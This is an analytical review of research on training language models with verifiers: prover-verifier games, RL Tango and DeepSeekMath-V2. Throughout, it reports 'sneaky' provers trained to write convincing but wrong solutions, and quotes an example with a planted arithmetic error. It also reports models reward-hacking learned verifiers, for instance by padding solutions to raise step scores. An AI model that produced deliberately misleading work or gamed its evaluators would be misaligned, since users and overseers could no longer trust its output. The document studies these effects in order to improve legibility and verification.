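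They attribute this to the two roles drifting into different writing styles too early. If nearly everything in one style is right and nearly everything in the other is wrong, the verifier can score solutions by style and never learn to check them. Results from a very small classifier support this explanation. It could easily tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training with the reward that respects the theorem. With signed relative convincingness, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last. However, they may not have tuned the losing reward as well as the winning one.

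### Forty-five seconds to check a solution

The control was a prover trained with PPO on an outcome reward alone, with no verifier. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct.

To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting prover, the control after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions in random order, worked for at most four hours and got no feedback. After excluding four people whose judgements were no better than chance, the researchers were left with 15,983 judgements.

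People judged the control's solutions more slowly and less accurately than the starting prover's, especially on problems the control could not solve reliably. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports nearly twice as many errors. The helpful prover's solutions became quicker and easier to judge from round to round, and by the end people judged them about as well as the starting prover's.

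Joint training made solutions more legible but clearly less accurate than training only the answerer did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the control. According to OpenAI, the game kept half of the control's gain in accuracy, which would put the starting prover at about 40 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a *legibility tax*.

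The size of the tax depends on when one stops training the control. Stopping earlier would have made its solutions less accurate but easier to read, and Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The test also left out every problem for which a prover's 128 sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, around a third of the problems in each round. The results therefore describe only problems the prover solves some of the time, from a single, fairly easy dataset.

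Both models restart from the same weights each round, so comparing rounds provides a rough control for joint training. In the first round, the verifier has seen only the untrained prover's mistakes. In later rounds, it has also seen solutions written to fool earlier verifiers, and the helpful prover trained against it becomes more accurate and more legible. This suggests that letting each role learn from the other's output helps. But later rounds last longer, because the sneaky prover takes more steps to succeed, so some of the gain in accuracy could come from the extra training. Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and rounds of fixed length.

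Weaker evidence from newer models suggests that accuracy and legibility may diverge more widely. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they then solved the problem correctly. Across 12 open models and about 84,000 pieces of reasoning in mathematics, science and logic, the reasoning of more accurate models tended to be less useful to the small ones (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh of the 12 for usefulness.

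But Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, was the most useful. The twelve models also differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation cannot show that training for correctness caused the difference. Kirchner and colleagues' control is better evidence on that point because it compares the same model before and after such training.

### How large the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues express the verifier's size as a fraction of the compute used in the prover's first phase of training. The human checks used a run in which this fraction was about a thousandth. Training went similarly with fractions up to about a sixtieth.

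With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One problem was to find the age of a man who is five times as old as a girl, who is three times as old as a three-year-old. The prover began with many promises to define "useful concepts" and ended by stating that the man had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check even a clear solution, so the prover learns to write whatever raises the score.

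A verifier as large as the prover failed in another way. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not get more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A strong verifier probably also puts little pressure on the prover to write simply, since it can follow difficult solutions. They do not rule out poor training settings as the cause of either failure, and they tuned one of the main settings, the mixture of old and new solutions, only for the verifier a thousandth the prover's size.

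### The rising cost of fooling the verifier

The sneaky prover needed more training steps with each round to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. This could have been because it shared its weights with the helpful prover, since training one role disturbs the other. To rule that out, Kirchner and colleagues froze the verifiers from five rounds and attacked each with new provers that had only the sneaky role. For both role-based rewards, they counted an attack as successful when 95 per cent of the new prover's solutions were wrong and these scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

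Verifiers from later rounds took more steps to fool, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from a set with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. These results fall far short of testing soundness, which requires resisting every prover in the family, because they cover only a handful of attacks by one training method.

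The solutions that fooled the verifier changed over the rounds. An early one answers a question about how many glasses of lemonade are left unsold by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the number of relatives that lemonade sellers have. A solution from round 3 works out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Its steps are orderly, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. That rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each of two flatmates pays $100 instead of $75.

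When GPT-4 rated short passages of such solutions for validity, the worst passage in each still rated poorly, but the average rating improved. The errors had become fewer and more isolated. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using solutions like these to train critics. SPC, a later method, trains a critic against a model that plants errors.

The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch, which the paper's abstract lists among the main findings. This evidence comes from a pilot study, not the 45-second experiment. Ten people had a minute for each solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. If they grew tired or careless, their accuracy would have fallen in later rounds even if the solutions were no harder to judge. Practice could have had the opposite effect and hidden part of a real decline. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot may be flawed. The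 human data on verifiers as large as the prover also depend on the pilot, but the finding that the helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge does not.

### Rewarding only the verifier's score

In another variant, the prover isn't assigned a role, and its whole reward is the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues call this "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. The method resembles the common practice of training a language model against a learned reward model. The prover becomes more accurate at first, but then it learns to produce wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, and its accuracy collapses. Each round ends when accuracy falls below 20 per cent. Right and wrong solutions from throughout the round then help train the next verifier.

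This variant separates the effects of retraining the verifier from those of the two roles. Retraining alone helped considerably. In later rounds, the prover generally needed more steps before its accuracy collapsed, and among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds to withstand a full 8,000 steps. But the resulting verifiers did not consistently last longer against sneaky provers trained with the other two rewards.

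People judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds. If that result is sound, a verifier can become harder to fool without the solutions becoming easier for people to check, and improving people's accuracy would depend on the helpful and sneaky roles. But the human data for this variant come from the same pilot study, which had only ten people and presented the rounds in order, so they are poor evidence that the variant fails to help.

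### A separate translator

Part of the legibility tax may arise because the prover has to work out the answer in the same text that it presents for checking. The verifier tends to score simple text higher, which could interfere with the reasoning needed for hard problems. Kirchner and colleagues raised this possibility and suggested having one model find the answer and another write it up.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a *solver* only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the *translator*, learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that they are easy to check. Their definition of completeness no longer requires the system's answers to be correct, only that the verifier accept the translations whose answers are correct. A system that gets some problems wrong can still be fully checkable, provided the verifier rejects its mistakes.

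The translator plays two roles against the verifier. The *faithful* translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. The *sneaky* translator has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and its prompt includes the true answer so that it can avoid giving it. Kim and Lee prove a theorem much like that of Kirchner and colleagues. Under similar idealised assumptions, the players are at a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and completeness and soundness hold.

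Their reward follows signed relative convincingness except when the solver's answer is wrong. In that case, a faithful translation that scores above the group average earns a negative reward, so the translator has little incentive to make a mistake look as convincing as possible. A translation that scores below average gets a flat −2. This is always the lower reward, because standardising the scores within groups of four keeps the penalty for being convincing below 2.

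Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an old and weak model by 2026, for the solver and the translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K, the untrained model scored 9.6 per cent and the trained solver scored 57.0 per cent. After translation, the score was 56.9 per cent. A baseline prover that they trained in the ordinary game scored only 22.3 per cent.

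The translated score is weak evidence about the game itself, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so 99.8 per cent of the time on test problems, so accuracy could hardly have fallen. All of the accuracy gain over the untrained model comes from training the solver alone, and joint training affects only how the system presents its answers.

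The 35-point gap with the ordinary game is also harder to interpret than it looks. The translator starts from the solver's complete solution, while the baseline prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee say this lack of room could be another main cause of the baseline's low accuracy. A fairer baseline would let the prover reason privately first and show the verifier only the proof.

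The baseline also differed from Kirchner and colleagues' method in other ways, including the models, the reinforcement-learning algorithm and the verifier's loss. Its training stopped after four rounds, compared with eight for the translator, because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. The 22.3 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the legibility tax in general.

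Kim and Lee tested no human readers, so whether the translations are easier to check is uncertain. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but their own example shows that shortening can remove a step the reader needs. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 one day and three times as many the next. Before training, the faithful translator wrote out the last step, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it gave the two daily figures and then the answer, 168, without the addition. The sneaky translator's solution gave the same two figures and the answer 126. The two solutions take almost the same steps, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which is right.

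## RL Tango: a solver and a step-by-step verifier trained in turns

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier learned from wrong solutions that a prover had written to fool it. *RL Tango* (Zha and colleagues, 2025) has no such adversary. Its answerer is always trained to solve problems correctly, and the verifier learns from the answerer's unintended mistakes. The verifier labels every step of a solution, and those labels become part of the answerer's reward. The aim is again accuracy, and after training the answerer is used without the verifier.

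An outcome reward treats all the steps of a solution alike, and it rewards correct answers even when the reasoning is faulty. In an example from *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the task is to find a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams in as few weighings as possible. The solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which would not balance even if every coin were genuine, yet it ends with the correct answer of two weighings. Ye, Yu and colleagues had Claude check a sample of 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Claude found flawed reasoning in 26 per cent of those with correct answers.

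### The training loop

Tango's answerer starts from that same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It first learns to write solutions in marked steps through supervised fine-tuning on examples from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The verifier is Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics but can read longer texts. Reinforcement learning then uses 455,000 problems with known answers.

The verifier first trains alone for 40 updates, to learn the format and become reasonably accurate before its labels affect the answerer's training. Training then alternates between three answerer updates and one verifier update, because the answerer learns more slowly.

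In an answerer update, the answerer writes five solutions to each problem. The verifier labels every step of each solution correct or incorrect and gives a verdict on the whole solution. Of the verifier's output, only the step labels affect the answerer. The answerer's outcome reward comes from comparing its final answer with the known one.

In a verifier update, the answerer writes one solution and the verifier reviews it five times. A review earns 1 if its final verdict is right, plus up to 0.8 for format, which includes labelling exactly as many steps as the solution has. Verifier training uses no true labels for individual steps, so it doesn't directly correct the verifier for misjudging one.

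### A four-step solution

In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K if the verifier approves it and −1/K if not. Zha and colleagues then normalise these rewards as GRPO does, over all the steps in the group of solutions. A token's step advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and every later one. Training uses a blend:

advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage.

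With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001. Early on, the step labels help steer the answerer's exploration. Later they carry little weight, so the answerer gains little by exploiting the verifier's errors.

Suppose the answerer writes two four-step solutions to a problem (two instead of five, for simplicity). The verifier approves every step of the first, which is right. The second is wrong, and the verifier faults its last two steps. The eight step rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.217, and the outcome advantages are +1 and −1. The wrong solution then gets these values:

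| Step | Label | Step reward | Normalised | Step advantage | Blend at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | +0.25 | +0.58 | −2.31 | −1.13 |
| 2 | correct | +0.25 | +0.58 | −2.89 | −1.19 |
| 3 | incorrect | −0.25 | −1.73 | −3.46 | −1.25 |
| 4 | incorrect | −0.25 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.07 |

Ordinary GRPO would give every token an advantage of −1. Here the penalty is largest at step 3, where the solution first goes wrong, but the differences between steps are modest even at the start of training. Steps 1 and 2 are also penalized, even though the verifier approved them, because their advantage includes the steps that follow.

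The step labels probably matter more when all five solutions to a problem are wrong. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal in that case, but Tango can still favor solutions with fewer steps marked wrong. However, there is also no difference in outcome reward to outweigh the verifier's mistakes.

Zha and colleagues divide by K so that the answerer has no incentive to write more or fewer steps. In the equations as written, subtracting the group mean partly undoes this. If the verifier approves every step of a four-step solution and an eight-step solution, their steps earn 0.25 and 0.125 each. The mean over all twelve steps is about 0.17, so every step of the longer solution counts as below average. If the verifier faults every step of both, the longer solution's steps count as above average. The formula therefore favours short solutions among those the verifier approves and long ones among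 those it rejects.

### Why the verifier drifts towards "incorrect"

Early in training, most of the answerer's solutions are wrong. If 90 out of 100 are wrong, a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is right 90 per cent of the time. Zha and colleagues found that with unmodified GRPO the verifier quickly learned to do this, and its step labels became poor guidance for the answerer.

Once the verifier has learned to call every solution incorrect, the habit is hard to break. While it still can't tell right solutions from wrong ones, 90 wrong solutions push it towards "incorrect" and 10 right ones push it towards "correct". When all five reviews of a solution give the same verdict, even a wrong one, their advantages are zero apart from any effect of format differences. So once every review gives the verdict "incorrect", the 10 right solutions can no longer correct the verifier.

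The remedy is to multiply each review's advantage by a weight that depends on whether the solution was actually right or wrong. The weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in that class. In the example, a review of a right solution gets 1/√10, or about 0.32, and a review of a wrong one gets 1/√90, or about 0.11, so each review of a right solution counts three times as much.

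This weighting reduces the imbalance between wrong and right solutions from 9:1 to 3:1, since the wrong ones still have a total weight of about 9.5 against 3.2 for the right ones. Weights inversely proportional to the class sizes would have made the totals equal. The square root evidently reduces the imbalance enough for the verifier to learn to tell solutions apart before it settles into labelling them all wrong. A running average of the class counts keeps the weights from jumping between batches.

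### Results on mathematics problems

After 200 answerer updates, Tango averaged 46.1 per cent on five sets of competition problems, compared with 37.0 for an answerer trained with ordinary GRPO for the same number of updates. Both started from the same fine-tuned model, which scored 25.8. The gain was similar with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, where the average rose from 37.2 to 46.7 and from 37.1 to 46.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. On four tests outside mathematics, including logic puzzles and questions about tables, the average rose from 57.6 to 61.1.

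The mathematics average weights small and large tests equally. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the rise from 10.0 to 20.0 per cent is three more correct answers. Tango also solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and six more out of 40 on AMC 2023. These eleven problems account for about 70 per cent of the gain in the average. The rise on MATH-500, from 74.6 to 81.4 per cent, is more reliable because it represents 34 more correct answers.

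The nearest rival is PRIME, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. PRIME also trains a second model alongside the answerer, but that model writes nothing. It gives each token y_t a reward of

β log( π_φ(y_t | text so far) / π_ref(y_t | text so far) ),

where π_φ is the reward model and π_ref is its frozen copy, as in DPO. Training adjusts π_φ so that the sum of these rewards over a solution predicts whether the final answer is right. Like Tango's verifier, the reward model learns about the parts of a solution only from the correctness of the whole. After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0 per cent on seven mathematics and coding tests, compared with 36.9 for outcome rewards alone.

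Zha and colleagues reran PRIME with the same base model and data and got a better result than the best one Cui and colleagues had published.

| Test | Ordinary GRPO | Tango, 200 updates | PRIME, rerun | Tango, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
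| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Average | 37.0 | 46.1 | 44.8 | 49.5 |

The longer Tango run beats PRIME by 4.7 points on average, but most of that comes from seven problems on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. The lead is 2.0 and 1.6 points on the two larger tests. In a separate comparison after 200 updates each, Tango was ahead of PRIME on every test, and ahead of a reward model that scores only whole solutions. The joint training of answerer and verifier, which Zha and colleagues credit for the gains, can't explain the lead over PRIME, because PRIME also updates both models. The more obvious difference is that Tango's verifier writes out its reasoning before it judges.

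A later result raises doubts about Tango's GRPO baseline. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO, and it scored 81.6 per cent on MATH-500, 45.5 on OlympiadBench, 64.4 on AMC 2023 and 20.6 on AIME 2024. Its average over these four tests is 53.0, compared with 52.6 for Tango after 200 updates, 56.1 for Tango after 300, and 43.7 for Tango's GRPO control. The two papers used different training problems, and Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem while Zha and colleagues took one. Still, the result shows that ordinary GRPO can get much more out of this model than it did in Tango's control. Tango's verifier might have improved the stronger baseline too.

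### The cost of the verifier

Tango reached the MATH-500 accuracy of the full GRPO run after only 60 answerer updates, which Zha and colleagues describe as a 3.3-fold improvement in training efficiency. That figure excludes the verifier's work. For each place in the batch, the two models write 600 solutions and reviews during the 60 answerer updates. The 20 verifier updates in between add 120 outputs and the warm-up adds 240, for a total of 960. The GRPO run writes 1,000 in its 200 updates. By this count Tango writes only 4% fewer outputs, although it still makes fewer weight updates, 120 in all.

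Over the full 200 answerer updates, Tango generates about 2.6 times as many outputs as GRPO. The reviews are also fairly long because they analyze every step. RL Tango lacks a control that gives GRPO the same total compute, either through more updates or more solutions per problem. PRIME's reward model needs much less compute than Tango's verifier because it only scores existing text. An update took 680 seconds with the reward model and 531 without it.

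*V₁* (2026) makes a fairer comparison for a related kind of joint training, on programming problems. The control uses all eight of its outputs per problem for solutions, while the joint runs use four for solutions and four for verification. Training the control for longer, with fewer outputs per problem, did not improve it, so the paper attributes its gains to the joint objective. This supports joint training in general, but the paper's best-performing design trains the verifier on pairs of solutions and does not use Tango's step rewards.

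### Freezing one role

Zha and colleagues ran their one-role controls on a much easier task. The model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, so true labels for every step were easy to generate. Both roles used Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training lists had two to ten words, and test lists had up to twelve.

When the answerer was frozen, the verifier improved at first and then levelled off, on both step labels and final verdicts. It kept improving when the two were trained together. Zha and colleagues attribute the plateau to the frozen answerer's lack of variety, since it keeps making the same sorts of mistakes.

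With the verifier frozen, the answerer did not improve for the first 20 updates. It started to learn only as α fell and the outcome reward gained weight, and it ended up performing worse than an answerer trained by ordinary GRPO with no verifier. On this task, the answerer trained jointly with the verifier outperformed both.

The frozen verifier was weak, however. It had received little more than brief training on the format, and Zha and colleagues blame its inaccurate labels for the slow start. A better control would train the verifier against the original answerer until it stopped improving, freeze it, and only then train the answerer. If that answerer performed as well as the jointly trained one, the benefit would come from having a competent verifier, and training the two in turns would be unnecessary.

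None of the main 7B runs has a frozen-verifier control, but two other experiments with models of that size come close. Cui and colleagues took a reward model already trained on 500,000 extra solutions and either froze it or kept updating it. The frozen model was accurate at first but gradually got worse at telling the answerer's right solutions from its wrong ones, and the answerer trained with it did worse than the one trained with the updated model. This is good evidence that a frozen scorer becomes less accurate as the answerer trains, though the scorer tested here doesn't reason in words.

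When Ye and colleagues added the step scores of a strong frozen verifier to the outcome reward, average accuracy fell to 47.3 per cent, from 49.9 with GRPO alone. The answerer had learned to write long, repetitive solutions, which raised its average step score. However, they gave the step scores a large, constant weight, which Tango's small, fading α is meant to avoid. They list Tango among methods that mix step and outcome rewards and object that its verifier learns step scores only indirectly, but they did not test it.

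Their own method uses the same frozen verifier as a filter. It generates more solutions than it needs, then discards those with right answers but low-scoring steps and, in one version, also those with wrong answers but high-scoring steps. The answerer then trains on the outcome reward alone. This raised average accuracy to 51.7 per cent, so a frozen verifier can be useful at this scale, at least when its scores are not used as the reward.

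### How well the verifier finds mistakes

ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one. Tango's verifier averaged 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the model it started from. The best of the other 7B and 8B verifiers in Zha and colleagues' comparison averaged 42.1. It was much better than Tango's verifier on school problems but much worse on the two hardest sets. On those two sets, Tango's verifier also beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which had a slightly higher average of 45.5.

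It is not obvious that a reward for the final verdict should teach a model to judge steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, give a partial explanation. Let Z be the reasoning in a review, Y the true step labels, D whether the solution is really right, and R what the model can tell before it starts to write. If P_e is the share of wrong verdicts, then

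I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the steps. It must be large when the verdict is hard to guess in advance, the verifier is usually right, and the step labels nearly settle whether the answer is right. With invented values of 0.9 bits for the first term, 10 per cent wrong verdicts (0.47 bits) and 0.1 bits for the last term, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps. With 25 per cent wrong verdicts, the bound falls just below zero and guarantees nothing. For a whole solution, 0.33 bits is little, and the bound doesn't cover the labels that the verifier finally writes.

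Two examples in Zha and colleagues' appendix show that accurate labels and correct verdicts don't always go together. In a last-letter problem, the answerer got three of the ten letters wrong. The verifier found all three errors but still declared the solution correct, so its verdict earned no reward despite the accurate labels. In a mathematics problem, the verifier rightly rejected the answer 1,000 (the correct answer is 901) and would have earned the full reward, even though one of its objections mistook ranges of log n for ranges of n.

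Fan and colleagues trained verifiers with almost the same reward as Tango's, but trained no answerer alongside them. Training on about 3,200 solutions labelled only right or wrong raised a four-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, and that of a non-reasoning model of the same size from 63.8 to 77.7. Both models were newer and stronger than Tango's starting model, so their scores can't be compared directly with Tango's 43.9. But the gains show that a verifier can learn a lot about judging steps without an answerer learning at the same time.

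Reasoning in words was essential. When Fan and colleagues had the ordinary model write only labels, it gained 0.7 points instead of 13.9. A PRIME-style reward model built on the same four-billion-parameter model reached only 41.5 with about 197,000 labelled solutions. These results fit the idea that Tango outperforms PRIME because of its written reviews.

When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its final verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, apparently because the model had found ways to guess the verdict without checking the steps properly. The same could have happened unnoticed in Tango's 7B runs, because Zha and colleagues tracked only final verdicts during training and measured ProcessBench at the end. Both methods also need problems whose final answers a program can check, so neither can be used on the proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2 handles.

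## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof writer and a proof grader

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. There is no final answer for a program to check, so the outcome reward that RL Tango relies on cannot be used. Even when a problem has a final answer, this reward is imperfect, because a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and tend to accept invalid proofs when asked to check them.

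Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published their method in November 2025. They train a *grader* (the verifier) to score written proofs, then use its scores to train a *writer* (the answerer). Both start from the same model.

### Training the grader on human scores

Training used 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them, revising each over several rounds because its first versions were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to proofs with a fatal error or critical gap.

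The grader sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It writes a review that lists any faults and ends in a score. Reinforcement learning rewards a correctly formatted review with

1 − |grader's score − human score|.

This reward does not depend on whether the faults the grader describes are real. Suppose a proof that n³ − n is always divisible by 6 correctly factorises it as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and shows that one of these three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, but never explains why one of them is even. A mathematician gives the proof 0.5 because of this omission. A grader that also gives 0.5, but claims that the factorisation is wrong, earns the full reward. A writer that acted on this review would try to fix the factorisation, which was already correct.

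### Meta-verification

To discourage invented faults, Shao and colleagues added a second step, *meta-verification*, which checks the grader's reviews. Mathematicians rated a set of these reviews 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers used the ratings to train a meta-verifier with the same kind of reinforcement learning. A review gets 0 if all the faults it reports are invalid and 0.5 if only some are invalid. If every reported fault is real, the review gets 1, unless it describes something inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't match the faults, in which case it gets 0.5.

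They then continued training the grader with its old reward multiplied by this rating. The review that blames the factorisation now gets no reward, even though its score is right. The grader also trained on the mathematicians' ratings, so one model learned both to grade proofs and to rate reviews.

The meta-verification instructions deliberately count a review that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore catches faults that the grader invents but not those it misses. Only the comparison with the proof's true score penalises the grader for missing faults.

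On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the grader's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so the grader may partly have learned to write reviews that the meta-verifier rates highly even if they are no better. New ratings by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

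### Paying the writer to admit flaws

The simplest way to train the writer is to reward it with the grader's score. Shao and colleagues found that the writer could improve a proof when the grader pointed out its flaws. But when they asked it to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws.

They therefore had the writer follow each proof with a review and a score in the grader's format. The grader scores the proof and also rates the writer's review, as in meta-verification. A correctly formatted response earns

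reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × review rating.

The table applies this to the divisibility problem, with invented scores. One attempt is the proof that doesn't explain why one factor is even. Another consists only of tests for n from 1 to 10, presented as a proof of the pattern.

| Proof | Proof score | Writer's self-assessment | Self-score | Review rating | Reward |
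|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a step | 0.5 | No faults | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Omits a step | 0.5 | Names the missing step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Omits a step | 0.5 | Blames the factorisation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Tests ten cases | 0 | No faults | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Tests ten cases | 0 | Says ten cases prove nothing general | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Complete | 1 | No faults | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting the missing step scores 0.62, while claiming the proof is perfect scores 0.50. Blaming the wrong step scores lower than either, so admitting a flaw helps only if the writer identifies the right one. A complete proof with an accurate assessment scores highest, which rewards the writer for fixing any flaw it can find before it finishes.

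Suppose the writer suspects one step, which is either sound or fatally wrong. Reporting it raises the reward by 0.24 if the step is wrong and lowers it by 0.24 if the step is sound, so the writer should report it only when the step is more likely wrong than sound. Changing the weight on self-assessment would change both amounts equally, so the threshold would stay at 50 per cent.

On problems the writer can't solve at all, training rewards only accurate self-assessment, and the weight on it matters less. If all eight attempts at a problem score 0 and two of them admit a real fatal flaw, those two earn 0.24 and the rest earn nothing. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, the two get the same advantage as if they had solved the problem.

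### Labelling harder proofs automatically

In each training iteration, Shao and colleagues train the grader first, then use its weights to start the writer, which they train to write proofs. The next iteration's grader starts from a checkpoint fine-tuned on selected outputs to combine grading and proof writing. As the writer improves, its errors become subtler, and the grader needs new examples with reliable scores.

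At first people scored the new proofs, with several of the grader's reviews to help them find faults. Shao and colleagues later automated the process:

1. The grader reviews each proof many times independently.
2. Every review that reports a fault goes through meta-verification several times, and counts as valid only if a majority of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid reviews agree on the lowest score that any review gave, that score becomes the label.
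4. If no review finds a valid fault, the label is 1. Any remaining proof is discarded or goes to a human expert.

Repeated reviews can find flaws that a single review would usually miss. If one review has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of eight independent reviews notices it is 57 per cent, and with 64 reviews it is 99.9 per cent. Training the next grader on the resulting labels can then teach it to notice in one review what previously took dozens.

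In the last two iterations, automatic labels completely replaced human labels. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no rate of agreement.

### Refinement, search and contest results

Because the trained writer can assess its own proofs, it can revise them without a separate grader. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. The model wrote a proof and a self-assessment, then used both to try again until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on attempts. The average grade rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. The proofs the model scored highest were also clearly better than average.

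In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter proof writer, partly on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 40.0 per cent with one attempt and 54.0 per cent with DeepSeek's method of alternating between writing and checking, which used 17 times as many tokens.

DeepSeek's refinement test scored each proof by a majority vote over 32 reviews from the final grader, which is a weak way to catch errors. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting hardly improves error detection, whereas rejecting a proof when any review finds a fault improves it steadily. A flaw that only one review in ten notices would almost always survive a majority vote. Shao and colleagues also used majority votes by their own grader to compare one-shot proofs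 on 91 in-house problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas, but it was the only one of the three trained to satisfy that grader.

The contest results are more convincing because mathematicians graded the proofs. The final writer produced these proofs through a large search in which it also acted as the grader. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and reviewed each proof 64 times. In each later round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reviews, and wrote one revision for each proof-review pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds.

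| Test | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score is 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human competitor. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* lists scores of 99.0 per cent on the basic half of IMO-ProofBench and 61.9 per cent on the advanced half. DeepSeek's experts also graded this benchmark. Google DeepMind's Deep Think scored higher on the advanced half.

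The search takes a lot of compute. The first round generates 4,160 proofs and reviews per problem. If every revision also gets 64 reviews, each later round adds about 33,000, and a problem that reaches the round limit needs more than half a million. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but smaller search that NVIDIA used for its Nemotron system at the 2026 IMO. The system used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours on the six problems and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

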